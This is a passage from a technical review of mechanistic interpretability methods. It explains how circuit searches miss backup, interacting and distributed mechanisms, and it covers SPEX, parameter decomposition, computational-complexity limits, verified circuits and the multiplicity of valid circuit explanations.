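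Random halves are also a poor test for mechanisms with many backups. Suppose any one of ten features is enough for some behaviour. The behaviour fails only when all ten are off, which happens in one in 1,024 random subsets on average. A sample of 384 subsets has a 31% chance of including at least one failure. Otherwise, the ten features would appear to have no effect, and SAR would not detect their interaction.

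### Finding high-order interactions without testing every combination

Ma and colleagues can fit every pair because they start with only 16 features. The number of possible terms grows quickly, and with 100 parts there are about 79 million combinations of up to five. Two related methods look for the few combinations that matter without listing all of them. Both were designed mainly for parts of the input, such as words and sentences, but they work on anything a researcher can switch on and off.

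Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the example of a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". A method that scores "never" and "fails" separately misses the double negative that makes the review positive. SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, tries to find such combinations from the model's scores on many versions of the text, each with different words masked.

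SPEX uses the fact that any score that depends on which parts are on can be written as a sum of terms, one for each possible group of parts. Each term has a fixed size and changes sign whenever one part of its group switches on or off. Mathematicians call this a Fourier transform. A text of 1,000 words has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible terms, but SPEX assumes that only a few are large and that these involve few words, and it finds them in four steps.

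1. **Choose the masks.** The method selects masks in a pattern that combines all possible terms into 256 totals. Because few terms are large, many totals contain only one large term.
2. **Identify the term.** The researcher runs the same masks again with a chosen set of words switched. A total changes sign if its large term involves an odd number of the switched words.
3. **Decode the group.** The pattern of sign changes reveals which words are in the group. If the term involved one word out of eight, three repeats would be enough, just as three binary digits identify a number from 0 to 7. Larger groups need more repeats. SPEX chooses them with an error-correcting code, a technique engineers use to send messages over unreliable connections, so it can tolerate some wrong signs.
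4. **Subtract and repeat.** The method uses three different ways of combining terms into totals. Once it has found a term, it subtracts it everywhere, which can leave another total with just one large term.

To find interactions of up to five parts among 100, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model, far fewer than the 79 million possible combinations. Kang and colleagues tested it on inputs of up to about 1,000 words or sentences. On long inputs, it predicted the model's output on randomly masked text up to 20% better than methods that use only single effects. On one question that required facts from several Wikipedia articles, SPEX identified the three relevant sentences, out of 128, as the most important three-way interaction.

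That match is weaker evidence than it seems, because human annotators marked which sentences were relevant but not how they combine. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) makes this objection and adds that researchers have tested SPEX on only a few datasets, although it can be applied to almost any model. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail if a model's output depends on many interactions.

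In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by also assuming that interactions among larger groups usually come with interactions among smaller groups inside them. If three words interact, for example, some of the pairs among them usually do too. To measure this, they took the largest terms for an input and calculated, for each one, the share of its immediate subgroups that were also among the largest terms. The average was above 80% on two tasks.

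ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks, then uses gradient boosting to predict the results, training a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. A tree splits on one part at a time, so it finds interactions by building on smaller effects. The researcher then extracts the important terms from the trees without running the model again.

The three-of-five mechanism suits SPEX better than the tree-based method. It has only 17 nonzero terms: a constant, five single parts, ten triplets and the full group of five. That is few enough for SPEX even if the five parts sit among 1,000 others. But none of the ten triplets contains a pair with a nonzero term, and the mechanism scores 35% on Butler and colleagues' measure. The trees could still find it, because each part has an average effect that they can start from. They would do much worse on a mechanism that runs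 when an odd number of its parts are on, because every smaller effect averages to zero. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees perform poorly when large interactions lack smaller ones inside them.

*PolySAE* (2026) builds interactions into the dictionary by adding decoder terms for pairs and triplets of features. To find interesting triplets, the researchers started with pairs that interacted strongly and looked for the third feature that most affected each pair. These triplets were easy to interpret, and the third feature usually refined the meaning of the pair. But a search that starts from strong pairs would miss a mechanism in which no pair has an effect of its own.

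Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B. They switched off random sets of heads within a group of three layers, measured the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about US history, and used the results to choose which heads to keep. The model was more accurate with the heads ProxySPEX chose than with those chosen by their individual effects or with the best of 5,000 random sets. This held for the first three layers, three middle layers and the last three.

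Butler and colleagues found that interactions between heads, especially heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in the last layers than in the first. Ma and colleagues found the opposite trend for features, but the two results don't conflict. Ma and colleagues measured how the rest of the network combines features from one point, and late in the network few layers remain to combine them. Butler and colleagues removed several heads that write to the same stream, and late heads may duplicate or oppose one another.

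These studies have not yet applied either method to dictionary features, but the number of active features suggests where the methods might work. A dictionary such as Geneformer's has 32 active features at each position, well within the range of about 1,000 parts that Kang and colleagues tested. An input of 32 positions has 1,024 active features in one layer, so a full search of that layer on a longer input would exceed the range. Like an attribution graph, the resulting list of interactions would leave out features that become active only when a researcher removes others.

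## Mechanisms spread over many small contributions

A search can also miss a distributed mechanism, in which every part contributes a small share of the effect and no part is a backup for another. This can happen even when the parts don't interact, because each part's effect is too small to pass the cut-off.

Suppose 200 features each supply 0.5% of a model's score on some task, and the shares simply add up. The table compares this with 200 interchangeable backups, any one of which can do the whole job:

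| Features removed | Loss, distributed | Loss, interchangeable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0% |
| 2 | 1% | 0% |
| 100 | 50% | 0% |
| 199 | 99.5% | 0% |
| 200 | 100% | 100% |

A search that removes features one at a time and drops any effect below 1% returns an empty circuit in both cases. Unlike removing a backup, removing a single distributed feature does have an effect, so a lower threshold can find these features, but measurement noise makes this harder.

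Suppose the search covers 10,000 other features that have no effect, and noise gives each estimate a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. A threshold of 0.4% then keeps about 138 of the 200 real features, along with about 230 of the others. Using four times as many prompts would halve the noise, and the same threshold would then keep about 168 real features and almost none of the others.

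A partial circuit can be more misleading than an empty one, which at least shows that something is wrong. If one feature supplies 20% of the effect and 160 others supply 0.5% each, the search returns only the first. That feature may have a clear label and a convincing effect, but the 160 omitted features together supply the other 80%.

### How thresholds and pruning remove small contributions

Some methods use a fixed cut-off. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) used Marks and colleagues' code to find the earlier features that make a later feature fire. It kept a feature only if its estimated effect on the later feature's strength exceeded 0.4, and an edge only if its effect exceeded 0.04. These settings would exclude 20 features that each contributed 0.3, although together they would contribute 6.0.

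Ameisen and colleagues prune their attribution graphs by cumulative influence. They estimate each node's influence on the output along all paths, rank the nodes, and keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total. They then keep the edges that carry about 98% of the remaining influence. They describe these thresholds as arbitrary, chosen by hand to make the graphs small enough to read.

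This rule handles the 200 equal features much better, since it keeps 160 of them. It does worse when contributions are uneven. If ten features supply 8% each and 40 supply 0.5% each, it drops all 40 of the smaller ones. It never drops much more than 20% of the total, but it always drops the smallest contributions.

Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes. If the remaining 10% hold 80% of the influence, they have on average about 36 times as much influence per node as the discarded ones. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and the published diagrams show only some of them.

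### Neurons for rare words

Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, looked for distributed mechanisms for handling rare tokens in the last MLP layer of several GPT-2 and Pythia models, using 25,088 tokens of web text. They replaced one neuron's activity at a time with its average and measured how much the model's prediction error changed. For rare tokens, about 1% of the neurons formed a plateau, with more influence than the trend among the other neurons would predict. There was no plateau for common tokens.

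The plateau neurons were somewhat coordinated. Describing 95% of the variation in the activity of 100 such neurons would take 72 to 81 independent directions, depending on the model, compared with 82 to 90 for 100 random neurons.

The paper also concludes that these neurons are "spatially distributed", but neurons in an MLP layer have no positions relative to one another. The researchers measured whether the neurons divide into groups with related activity. The plateau neurons scored higher for grouping than random neurons in all five models (0.27 to 0.39, against 0.15 to 0.19), which looks more like weak grouping than none, although only one difference was statistically significant. The paper assigns some of the scores to different models in its text and its table.

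In a companion paper, Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, used a different grouping measure on two models and a broader definition of rare tokens, and found no difference from random neurons. Liu also tested whether particular attention heads supply the plateau neurons with information:

| Heads removed | Change in plateau activity, Pythia 410M | Change in plateau activity, GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
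| The most influential head | −7.8% | −8.2% |
| A random head | −7.1% | −7.4% |
| All heads in a layer | −42.1% | −45.3% |

No single head stands out, so a search for the head responsible would fail. Unlike in the example of 200 features, the individual effects don't sum to the measured drop. GPT-2 XL has 25 heads per layer, and 25 effects of 7.4% would come to 185%, about four times that drop, so the heads' contributions seem to overlap. Liu acknowledges that the findings are correlational and that ablation may miss distributed redundancy.

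There is better evidence that rare tokens draw on more neurons than common tokens do. For common tokens, Liu found that a neuron's influence was inversely proportional to its rank raised to the power 1.84. If this held from the top-ranked neuron down, the top ten neurons would have about 90% of the summed influence. For rare tokens, the influence of each of the top 15 to 20 neurons was well above the fitted trend.

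Later work by Bayat Makou and colleagues makes it doubtful that rare tokens need a different mechanism. They gave five Pythia models a copying task, varied only how common the tokens were, and extracted 75 circuits. The circuits for rare tokens were systematically larger and had different edges, but the edges specific to one frequency band also worked for the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

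This result doesn't rule out Liu's plateau neurons. Copying a token is simpler than predicting a rare word from context. Bayat Makou and colleagues also treated whole heads and MLPs as units, so they could not have seen specialisation among the neurons inside one MLP.

### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

The evidence for distributed mechanisms is stronger for arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. The main results are for Llama 3 8B, where the later MLPs produce the answer. For each of the four operations, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

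Many of these neurons follow a narrow rule. One fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to properties such as whether the first number is even. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

Several narrow rules can together produce an exact answer that none of them computes alone. In an invented example, one rule adds a point to numbers from 150 to 180, another to numbers ending in 8, and a third to numbers from 140 to 165. Only 158 gets all three points. All three rules are necessary, because 158 would tie with 148 without the first, with every other number from 150 to 165 without the second, and with 168 and 178 without the third.

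The researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation to at least one rule, then removed all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy started at about 95% and fell by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts to which the rule applied, generally more than on other prompts. It didn't fall further partly because several other rules also favour the right answer. In Pythia 6.9B, removing the 25 neurons per layer that best matched a prompt's rules reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

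The model's mistakes also fit this account. Prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons than prompts it got right, but together those neurons pushed slightly less strongly towards the correct answer.

Nikankin and colleagues found these neurons by ranking them and keeping a fixed number per layer, which avoids the problem of an absolute cut-off. The rules are less certain, because the researchers defined them by eye and counted a neuron as following a rule if the overlap between the prompts that activated it most and the prompts the rule covers exceeded 0.6.

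Ameisen and colleagues later found a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using transcoder features instead of neurons. For 36 + 59, some features compute that a 6 and a 9 give a final digit of 5, while others estimate the size of the sum. Together they produce 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98, which has the correct tens digit but the wrong final digit.

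Ameisen and colleagues call this a graph of heuristics because the rules feed into one another. They could test every pair of two-digit numbers, but they had first mislabeled several features from ordinary text examples. One "6 + 9" feature had looked like a feature for sums ending in 5.

### Concepts that need more than one direction

The last digit of a sum wraps around from 9 to 0. Quantities that repeat like this fit naturally on a circle, which needs two dimensions. The small modular addition networks store numbers this way, because each wave has a cosine part and a sine part.

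If the days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle with Monday at (1, 0), Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43) and Friday is at (−0.90, −0.43). A researcher who studies only the first coordinate cannot tell Thursday from Friday, because it is the same for both. With both coordinates, "two days later" is a rotation of about 103 degrees from any starting day.

A sparse autoencoder trained on this circle would probably learn seven features, one per day, because each input then needs only one active feature. The reconstruction would be perfect, and all seven labels would be correct. But a list of seven separate features omits the order of the days, which the rotation depends on.

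When a model represents many values along a curve, a search that drops features with small average effects can miss the mechanism. Suppose a model represents the numbers from 0 to 999 this way, and the dictionary covers the curve with 100 features, each active on ten neighbouring numbers. On any one prompt, a single feature accounts for the whole effect. Averaged over all the numbers, each feature's effect is only 1%, so all 100 could fall below the search's threshold. The mechanism would look distributed only because the dictionary split the curve into many features.

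In large language models, there is less direct evidence for such shapes than for narrow arithmetic rules. Zhou and others (2024) found wave-like features in language models that answer addition prompts, but Nikankin and colleagues argue that the waves are only part of the mechanism. A dictionary could produce separate features for each final digit from either a circle or ten unrelated directions, so finding those features doesn't show which one the model uses. Goodfire has since published several papers on curved representations, including *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* (May 2026).

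### Grouping features by hand

One reply to all these cases is that researchers have chosen the wrong unit. If 200 features act together, researchers can treat them as one part and remove them together. For a circle, the group is the plane containing it, and moving a point around in that plane tests the rotation directly.

Ameisen and colleagues group related features into "supernodes". When their 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts. All three promote the same later features, and only the initial D matters for this prompt, so the researchers group them into one supernode.

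Lindsey and colleagues provide good evidence that such groups can capture a real step in a model's computation. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers Austin. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group but had little effect on the group that promotes naming a capital. Replacing the "Texas" group with features for California made the model answer Sacramento. The researchers fixed the groups before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

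Grouping by hand also hides several things:

- **Discarded features.** Researchers group features after pruning, so features that fell below the cut-off can't join a group.
- **Opposing effects.** The strength of a link between two groups is a weighted sum of the links between their members. If one member pushes a later group up by 0.9 and another pushes it down by 0.8, the diagram shows a weak link of 0.1. Ameisen and colleagues try to avoid this by grouping features whose effects have the same sign.
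- **Unequal members.** Suppressing a group of ten features shows that the group matters, even if two of them do all the work.
- **Mixed meanings.** The group for Michael Jordan included a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

Ameisen and colleagues say that manual grouping is labour-intensive and probably loses information. They also tried automatic clustering, but no single method produced all the groupings they needed. Different members of a group may be active on different prompts, which makes it hard to check whether a mechanism is general.

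When the researchers set a group's features to zero, the output often changed too little, so they had to push the features to negative multiples of their normal strength. They suspect that the grouped features capture only part of the mechanisms. Many small discarded contributions could explain this, as could reconstruction error.

### Decomposing the weights

Goodfire's parameter decomposition avoids grouping features by hand because it starts from the model's weights instead of its activity. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. It trains the pieces so that the model needs only a few of them for any one input, and removing the rest doesn't change the output.

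The earlier version of the method, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), checked this by removing random combinations of the supposedly unnecessary pieces. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) added an adversary, which uses optimisation to search for the most damaging combination to remove. The paper applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and found about 10,000 pieces in use, with an average of 205 mattering at each token position.

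Adversarially choosing which pieces to remove finds distributed mechanisms that removing all the pieces at once misses. Suppose 100 pieces each add 0.05 to the score for the wrong word "his", and another 100 each subtract 0.05. Removing all 200 changes nothing, so they look irrelevant, but removing only the second hundred raises the score for "his" by 5 points. The method must therefore count the pieces that lower the wrong word's score as part of the mechanism.

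Braun and colleagues measured the difference on "The princess lost her crown", where the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They searched for the pieces responsible, first without an adversary and then with one:

| | Found without adversary | Found with adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces kept | 6 | 150 |
| Probability of "her" with only these pieces | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Probability when an adversary removes other pieces | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

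The six pieces are easy to read. Some carry the information that a princess is female to the next word, and others detect from the verb that an object such as "her" may follow. They are enough to produce the answer, and they also work for "The lady lost her crown". But they do little to suppress the model's other possible answers, which many of the remaining 144 pieces may do together. Braun and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the published work on circuits.

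The method also finds attention behaviour that several heads share. One pair of pieces makes most heads in the second layer attend to recent tokens. The query piece determines what each head looks for, and ablating it greatly reduced that attention. Ablating a single head would have removed only part of it.

These gains make the result harder to interpret. Braun and colleagues traced the two strongest pathways in the 150-piece graph and did not try to explain the rest. The graph is also incomplete, since the adversary still lowers the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.443. On ordinary text, a short adversarial search moderately damaged the model's predictions, but a search eight times as long made them useless.

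It is unclear how much of this is a fault. An adversary can push a network into states it never enters in normal use, and the researchers say complete robustness may not be desirable. If the test is too strict, some of the 150 pieces don't belong in the mechanism.

Another option is to make models easier to decompose by forcing most of their weights to zero during training. Marin-Llobet and Heimer (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, found that 12% to 31% of the weights in such a model each have a single short description of what they do.

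## What an exhaustive search would cost and what it would return

The searches described so far miss backups, joint effects and small contributions because they test some features and skip others. The obvious remedy is to test everything. Researchers could remove every feature alone, or every combination up to some size, such as all pairs and all triples. They could also look for every circuit, meaning every subset of a network's parts that reproduces a behaviour on its own. Doubling the number of parts doubles the number of single tests, multiplies the pairs by about four and the triples by about eight, and squares the number of possible circuits.

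### Scaling up the Geneformer run

Kendiukhov's tracing of layer 5 in Geneformer gives a measured cost to start from. One laptop GPU (graphics processor) took 17.7 hours to remove 4,065 features one at a time in 20 cells and record the changes in three later layers. That is about 15.7 seconds per feature, or 0.78 seconds for each feature in each cell. If removing two or three features together takes as long as removing one, the same laptop would need these times for larger searches:

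| Search | Removals to test | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every active feature in layer 5 | 4,065 | 17.7 hours |
| Every active feature in all 18 layers | about 73,000 | 13 days |
| Every pair in layer 5 | 8.26 million | 4 years |
| Every pair across all 18 layers | 2.7 billion | 1,300 years |
| Every triple in layer 5 | 11.2 billion | 5,600 years |

Thirteen days is probably too high, because removing a part in a late layer leaves fewer layers to recompute. If the time is proportional to the number of later layers, the estimate falls to about nine days. Testing pairs within one layer is a poor substitute for testing pairs across layers, because a backup is often in a later layer than the part it replaces.

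The times for pairs and triples are probably too low, because a longer list of tests needs more cells per test. If noise alone pushes 4% of comparisons over Kendiukhov's threshold with 20 cells, searching all the pairs in layer 5 could produce over 4 billion false effects. With 200 cells, noise of the same kind would pass the threshold only a few times, but the search would take 41 years. Kendiukhov's experiment on triples, which used 200 cells, took 6.5 hours for eight triples. At that rate, all the triples in layer 5 would take about a million years.

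At the Geneformer speed, removing the 34 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary one at a time would take the laptop 17 years, or a thousand such laptops about six days. Testing all 578 trillion pairs of features would take the laptop 290 million years, and hardware ten million times as fast would still need 29 years. Sonnet is much larger than Geneformer, so each test would take more computation.

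Better engineering makes each test faster. Kendiukhov computed the runs without ablation once and stored them, which cut his tracing time from about 20 days to 17.7 hours. Another speedup of that size would cut the time to test the pairs in layer 5 to eight weeks, but testing the triples would still take two centuries.

Gradient estimates can save more computation. After removing one feature, a researcher can use a single backward pass to estimate what removing each of the others would do. Estimating all pairs then takes about as many runs as removing every feature once, and estimating all triples takes about as many as removing every pair. But each backward pass covers only one output, and the estimates fail where the model's response is saturated.

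Researchers can also restrict the search to features that are active on the same input. The 1,024 features active in one Geneformer layer on an input of 32 positions form 523,776 pairs, which would take about five days to test at 0.78 seconds each. But the results hold only for that input, so each new input requires another search. Random removals, as in SPEX, take far fewer runs if only a few interactions are large.

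None of these savings makes it possible to test every circuit. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are 2¹⁴⁴ subsets of heads, or about 2 × 10⁴³. A computer that tested a billion subsets a second would need about 7 × 10²⁶ years, even if it treated each head as a single part.

### Circuit problems that have no fast general method

These counts rule out trying every combination, but an algorithm might not have to. A list of 60 names has about 10⁸² possible orders, and a computer sorts it instantly without trying them all. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked which circuit problems allow a similar shortcut.

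They studied MLPs, treated single neurons as the parts, and usually removed neurons by setting them to zero. A problem counts as tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. For NP-hard problems, no such method exists unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt but nobody has disproved. The other classes in the table are at least as hard in this sense, and Σ₂ᵖ is probably harder than NP.

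| Problem | Known inputs | All possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find neurons that fire for one set of inputs and not for another | Tractable | Open |
| Find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the model's output | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count such circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Find at most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Check that removing any k or fewer neurons from a given list leaves the output unchanged | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
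| Find a working circuit and one neuron it cannot do without | Tractable | Open |

The two columns differ because a candidate circuit is harder to check for all possible inputs than for one known input. For a known input, running the circuit once shows whether it gives the model's output, so the difficulty lies in the number of candidates. For all possible inputs, checking even one candidate means showing that no input makes its output differ from the model's. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why a circuit can match the model on test data and fail elsewhere.

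The counting result bears most directly on exhaustive enumeration. Researchers have no efficient way even to count the valid circuits, so they generally can't check quickly that a list is complete.

The problems stay hard even when the network is shallow or has few inputs and outputs. Restricting the search to small sets of neurons does not help enough either, because trying every set of k neurons in a network of n takes roughly nᵏ tests. Adolfi and colleagues prove that, under another standard assumption, no method for finding the neurons whose removal changes the output has a running time that rises steeply with k but only gently with n. Such a method would make it feasible to find five neurons in a huge network. Accepting approximate answers does not help in general, because no efficient method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

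Checking for backups is easier when there are few candidate neurons. Twenty candidates have about a million subsets, however large the network is, so a researcher can remove each subset in turn. The researcher still has to identify the candidates first.

The last row of the table describes a **quasi-minimal circuit**, a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron known to be essential. Finding one takes very few tests. Suppose a network has 1,024 neurons in a fixed order, and it works when none are removed and fails when all are. The researcher removes the first 512. If the network still works, the next test removes the first 768, and if it fails, the first 256. After ten such tests, the researcher has found a number m such that removing the first m neurons is harmless but removing the first m + 1 breaks the behaviour. The neurons after the first m form the circuit, and neuron m +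 1 is the one known to be essential.

The guarantee is weak because, if the first neuron in the order is essential, every test fails and the method returns the whole network together with that neuron. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that greedy pruning, the usual automated search, is also better suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits than minimal ones, which would explain why its circuits often contain unnecessary parts.

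All these results concern the worst case. They show that any fast method must fail on some networks, but those need not be the networks that training produces. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes the problems easier, but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing methods often return unfaithful or oversized circuits. This evidence is limited, since a method can also fail because it is badly designed. There is also some evidence of helpful structure. When Ma and colleagues removed random halves of a set of 16 features, single and pairwise effects explained most of the results. For problems in the NP-complete cells, a practical option is to translate them into satisfiability problems, where the task is to decide whether some setting of true and false values meets a list of conditions. Modern solvers handle many large cases.

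The proofs cover individual neurons in MLPs, so they also apply to a search for neuron-level circuits in transformers, which contain MLPs, but they do not directly cover circuits made of dictionary features.

### Circuits that come with a proof

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) presents methods that return a circuit with a proof that it matches the model. The methods use a neural network verifier, a program that computes limits on a network's outputs over a region of inputs. They join a copy of the circuit to the full network, give both the same input, and use the verifier to bound the difference between their outputs.

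Suppose the circuit's output may differ from the model's by at most 0.5, and the verifier shows that the difference stays between −0.3 and 0.4 for every image within a small distance of a test image. The circuit then matches the model on all of those images, including the ones nobody has run. A second kind of proof shows that the circuit still matches when the parts outside it take any values they could have on inputs in that region, instead of being fixed at zero or at their average.

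The methods also differ in how small a circuit they guarantee. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six parts:

- v₁ copies x₂
- v₂ and v₃ both copy x₁
- v₄ and v₅ are both 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ
- v₆ is always 0

The network outputs 1 when an odd number of its parts are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, so the output always equals x₂.

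| Type of circuit | What it guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one part is essential | v₁ to v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller circuit inside it works | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works anywhere in the network | v₁ |

Single removals can be misleading. In the circuit v₁, v₂, v₃, removing v₂ alone breaks the circuit because nothing then cancels v₃, but removing both v₂ and v₃ leaves v₁, which works by itself.

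Stronger guarantees need more tests. For a network of 100 parts, the halving method needs about 7 tests to find a quasi-minimal circuit. A single greedy pass, which tries to remove each part once, needs 100. Repeating the pass until no single part can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit and needs up to 5,050 tests. As the number of parts grows, the number of tests grows logarithmically for the halving method, linearly for a single pass and quadratically for repeated passes.

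The single pass gives a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. The toy network violates this condition because v₁ works alone but v₁ and v₂ together do not. Counterweights could cause the same problem in a trained network. Hadad and colleagues prove that the condition holds if the circuit must work for all values of the removed parts over a wide enough region and the network could reach any mixture of those values. The mixture requirement is demanding because a single input sets the activity of every part at once.

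To get close to the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues search for blocking sets, sets of parts whose removal stops every circuit from working. In the earlier example, where D detects the repeated name and either A or B can turn it into the answer, the smallest blocking sets are D alone and the pair A and B. Any working circuit must include at least one part from each blocking set, so the smallest circuits are D with A and D with B. The blocking sets also show that A and B are backups for each other, which neither circuit shows by itself.

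Finding blocking sets means testing combinations again. With 100 parts, removing every set of up to three takes up to 166,750 tests, although the method can skip any set that contains a known blocking set. With this limit of three, the method gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit. Some of the circuits from the single greedy pass matched this bound, so they were as small as possible.

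Each test with a proof is also slow. Hadad and colleagues ran the greedy pass on small image classifiers, treating neurons as the parts for handwritten digits and filters, which are groups of neurons that detect one pattern across an image, for the other tasks. They compared circuits tested only on sample images with circuits that had a proof for a region around those images:

| Images | Time, samples only | Time, with proof | Circuits from samples that held across the region | Average size, samples only | Average size, with proof |
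|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.31 s | 612 s | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.11 s | 991 s | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 0.01 s | 180 s | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 |

The proved circuits all held across the whole region and were only slightly larger. A circuit found from samples counted as a failure if it broke on any input in the region, however unlikely, so the low percentages do not mean that these circuits usually fail in practice. They do show that matching the model on sample images is weak evidence that a circuit will match it on nearby images.

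The circuits in these experiments had about 5 to 66 parts. The classifiers come from verification benchmarks, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models. They expect their method to scale as verifiers improve. A proof also covers only the region around the chosen inputs and the circuit that the search happened to return.

### Every valid explanation of a tiny network

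*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) lists every circuit for a behaviour in networks small enough to search completely. One of these networks computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it has 18 connections and only 262,144 subsets of connections to search.

They ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then listed the ways to interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 or 0.6 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. If activity above 0.3 counts as "on", the neuron is an OR gate. If the cut-off is 0.75, it is an AND gate. Both interpretations fit the neuron's activity, and both may fit what the next layer does with it. The 85 circuits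 averaged 536 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

Some researchers work in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for the neurons that carry it out. They check a match by changing a step in the algorithm, making the corresponding change to the neurons, and comparing the two outputs. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 places in the same small network where one or the other matched perfectly.

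As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit interpretation. The counts of circuits and interpretations are lower bounds, because the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. With only five neurons in each hidden layer, a network has 40 connections, which form about a trillion subsets.

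Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They searched its last layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can continue through any of these, so if the earlier layers have at least one, the whole network has at least 3,209.

A long list of circuits does not necessarily mean a complicated network, because backups multiply the count. D, A and B give three valid circuits (D with A, D with B, and all three). If a mechanism has ten steps with two interchangeable heads for each, a circuit can keep either head or both at every step, which gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, valid circuits. Even when every part must be necessary, 1,024 remain. But the mechanism has only 20 heads, and a researcher could describe it completely in a sentence. Some of the 85 XOR circuits are probably related in this way, since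 Méloux and colleagues counted every circuit that worked, including any that contained a smaller working one.

Redundancy does not explain everything. A single neuron can fit both OR and AND, which are incompatible descriptions, and listing more circuits cannot settle which is right. Preferring the simplest explanation also failed to produce a single answer in these experiments.

The list of explanations might be shorter for networks trained on more tasks. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network of fixed size on more logic gates at once, up to four, the number of explanations fell. A language model performs many tasks, which could reduce the number of valid explanations for each one, but it also has far more parts, which could increase it. We can't tell from the toy experiments which effect is larger.

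Whether having many valid explanations is a problem depends on what they are for. Méloux and colleagues point out that a researcher who only wants to predict or control a model's behaviour may be satisfied with any explanation that makes this possible. For someone who wants to know how the network works, they suggest stricter criteria that require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and give a causal reason for leaving any part out.

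### 75 circuits for one copying task

The copying experiment by Bayat Makou and colleagues supports the same conclusion for language models. Because nobody can enumerate the circuits in these models, they ran a greedy search repeatedly and compared the results. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, so the correct next word was the target. For each of the five Pythia models, they made four sets of prompts, each from words of a different frequency, and a control set of mixed words. They repeated each search three times with new words. Finding the 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or nearly ten each.

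The circuits differed a lot, especially in the larger models. The table gives the average overlap between two circuits, measured as the share of their combined edges that appear in both.

| Model | Overlap, same word frequency | Overlap, different word frequency | Circuit accuracy recovered by edges found at all five settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 80% | 76% | 71% |
| Pythia 160M | 59% | 56% | 67% |
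| Pythia 410M | 45% | 43% | 53% |
| Pythia 1B | 48% | 47% | 45% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 39% | 37% | 14% |

Circuits for common and rare words overlapped only slightly less than circuits for different words of similar frequency. A researcher who had extracted only one circuit for each group would have missed the variation within groups, and could easily have concluded that the model copies rare words by a different mechanism.

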